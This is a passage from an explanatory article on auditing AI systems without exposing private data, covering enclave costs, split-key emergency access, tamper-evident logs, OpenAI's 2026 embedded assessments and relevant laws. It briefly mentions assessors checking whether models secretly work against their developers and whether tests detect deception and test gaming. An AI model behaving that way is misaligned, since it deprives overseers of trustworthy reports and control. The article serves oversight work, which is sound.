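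They tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The enclave could not use a GPU, so they compressed the model to fit.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
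| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The audit cost about 48 times as much in the enclave as on the GPU, mostly because the enclave ran on ordinary processors, which are slow at this work. A 10-million-token audit would cost $580 and take one machine about nine weeks in the enclave, compared with $12 and 14 hours on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a suitable GPU to reduce the cost to as little as five times that of the GPU alone. The NVIDIA benchmarks described earlier suggest the gap could be smaller still.

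Cost is therefore a temporary problem. A stolen attestation key is more worrying, because the thief could use it to sign a false audit result. Repeating the audit on several manufacturers' chips would make forgery harder, but a flaw in any one of those chips could then expose the model and the test. The compressed model scored lower, which shows why the auditor must test the version that customers will use.

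Cryptography can in principle replace the enclave. South describes zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a model's test score without revealing its weights. Schnabl and colleagues say such proofs are orders of magnitude slower than using an enclave.

The same arrangement could test the misuse classifier on real notes. Suppose the hospital's doctors mark 2,000 old notes as harmless and the hospital sends them, encrypted, to the enclave. The operator sends its classifier, and the enclave reports only that the classifier wrongly flagged 37 of them. The auditor learns that the false-alarm rate for real clinical notes is about 1.9% without reading any of the notes.

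Even an answer this short can reveal private data. If the auditor repeats the test without one patient's note and the total falls to 36, the auditor knows that the classifier flagged that patient. The enclave should limit repeat tests or add noise to the totals. A longer answer is riskier, particularly if a language model writes it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) points out that a model inside an enclave can reveal sensitive inputs in its output.

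### Opening real conversations

Some questions still require a person to read the text. For example, if the hospital's doctors say that summaries have become subtly misleading, auditors probably can't work out how from a count.

Auditors can ask for consent. Software could pick 1,000 conversations at random and ask the account holders whether an auditor may read them. If 400 agree and the auditor finds no misuse, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the misuse rate, but only among people who agreed. Someone planning a poisoning will refuse, so consent works better for finding widespread faults such as missing allergies, as it does with training data. The hospital would also need the patient's permission or some other lawful ground.

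When nobody can safely ask for consent, auditors may need emergency access. A sound procedure might work like this:

1. The auditor names one conversation and gives a reason for opening it.
2. Two people from different organisations approve, such as the operator's head of safety and a member of an independent board.
3. Each approver supplies half of the decryption key.
4. The text opens for an hour on a machine that cannot copy it.
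5. The system logs the request, the approvals and the reading, and the operator later tells the customer unless this would endanger someone.

Splitting the key prevents either approver from opening the conversation alone. In a simplified example, the key is 7,301. One approver holds 5,112, the other holds 2,189, and the system needs their sum. Real systems choose the parts so that neither one alone gives any hint of the key.

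A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it. If an employee edits entry 40 to hide a reading, that entry's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. The employee could recalculate the fingerprints in every later entry, so someone outside the company should regularly receive a copy of the latest fingerprint. The rewritten log would not match that copy.

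Such a log records only access through the official route. An engineer who copies the notes from a server leaves no entry, so the auditor also needs evidence that no other route exists. Attestation helps provide that evidence. The log also can't show whether the reasons people gave for access were honest. If a company approves 5,000 emergency requests a year, the auditor should read a sample of them.

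### What outside assessors get to see

Most of these methods involve giving a system inputs and examining its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this is not enough. Someone who can inspect a model's weights can search for its weaknesses more efficiently, study its internal activity, or train it further to reveal abilities that don't normally appear. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the training data, the documentation and the results of the company's own tests, which help explain why a model fails.

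This is a strong objection to relying on a test score, even a perfectly attested one. An enclave could run a program that examines a model's internal activity, but the auditor would have to write the program in advance, and investigators usually decide what to look at next based on what they have just found. But none of this deeper access necessarily requires seeing a customer's private conversations. An auditor can study the weights of the hospital's assistant without learning anything about the overdose patient, as long as nobody trained the model on the notes.

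In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Outside access had been much narrower before then. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) queried the model and read its unedited reasoning. Its confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve the published report.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. The company's list of what they may receive, depending on the task, includes unfinished versions of models, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, and discussions with the staff responsible (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

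| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
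| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of the tests | Six weeks; accepts no payment from OpenAI |

This is much better than querying a finished model, and it meets several of Casper and colleagues' demands. Much of the material comes from training, testing and OpenAI's own use of its models, so the assessors can learn a lot without reading customers' chats.

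OpenAI still controls what Transluce's staff see. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but not results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

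Apollo's terms with OpenAI make it hard to use what employees say. Apollo can publish information from a conversation with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the agreement. This right is valuable because it lets readers tell whether Apollo found no problem or was unable to look.

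In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots", and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage a whistleblower. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

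### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months. For most systems, the Act does not require logs to contain the full text, so an operator might comply by recording only times, software versions and alerts. Most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance, although regulators can demand documents and, in some circumstances, source code. The European Commission can also evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so.

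The Digital Services Act goes further for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. An assistant sold only to hospitals would have far fewer users than that.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published framework but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

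Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. The American laws mainly address catastrophic risks, so a developer could comply with all three while its assistant still left allergies out of discharge summaries.
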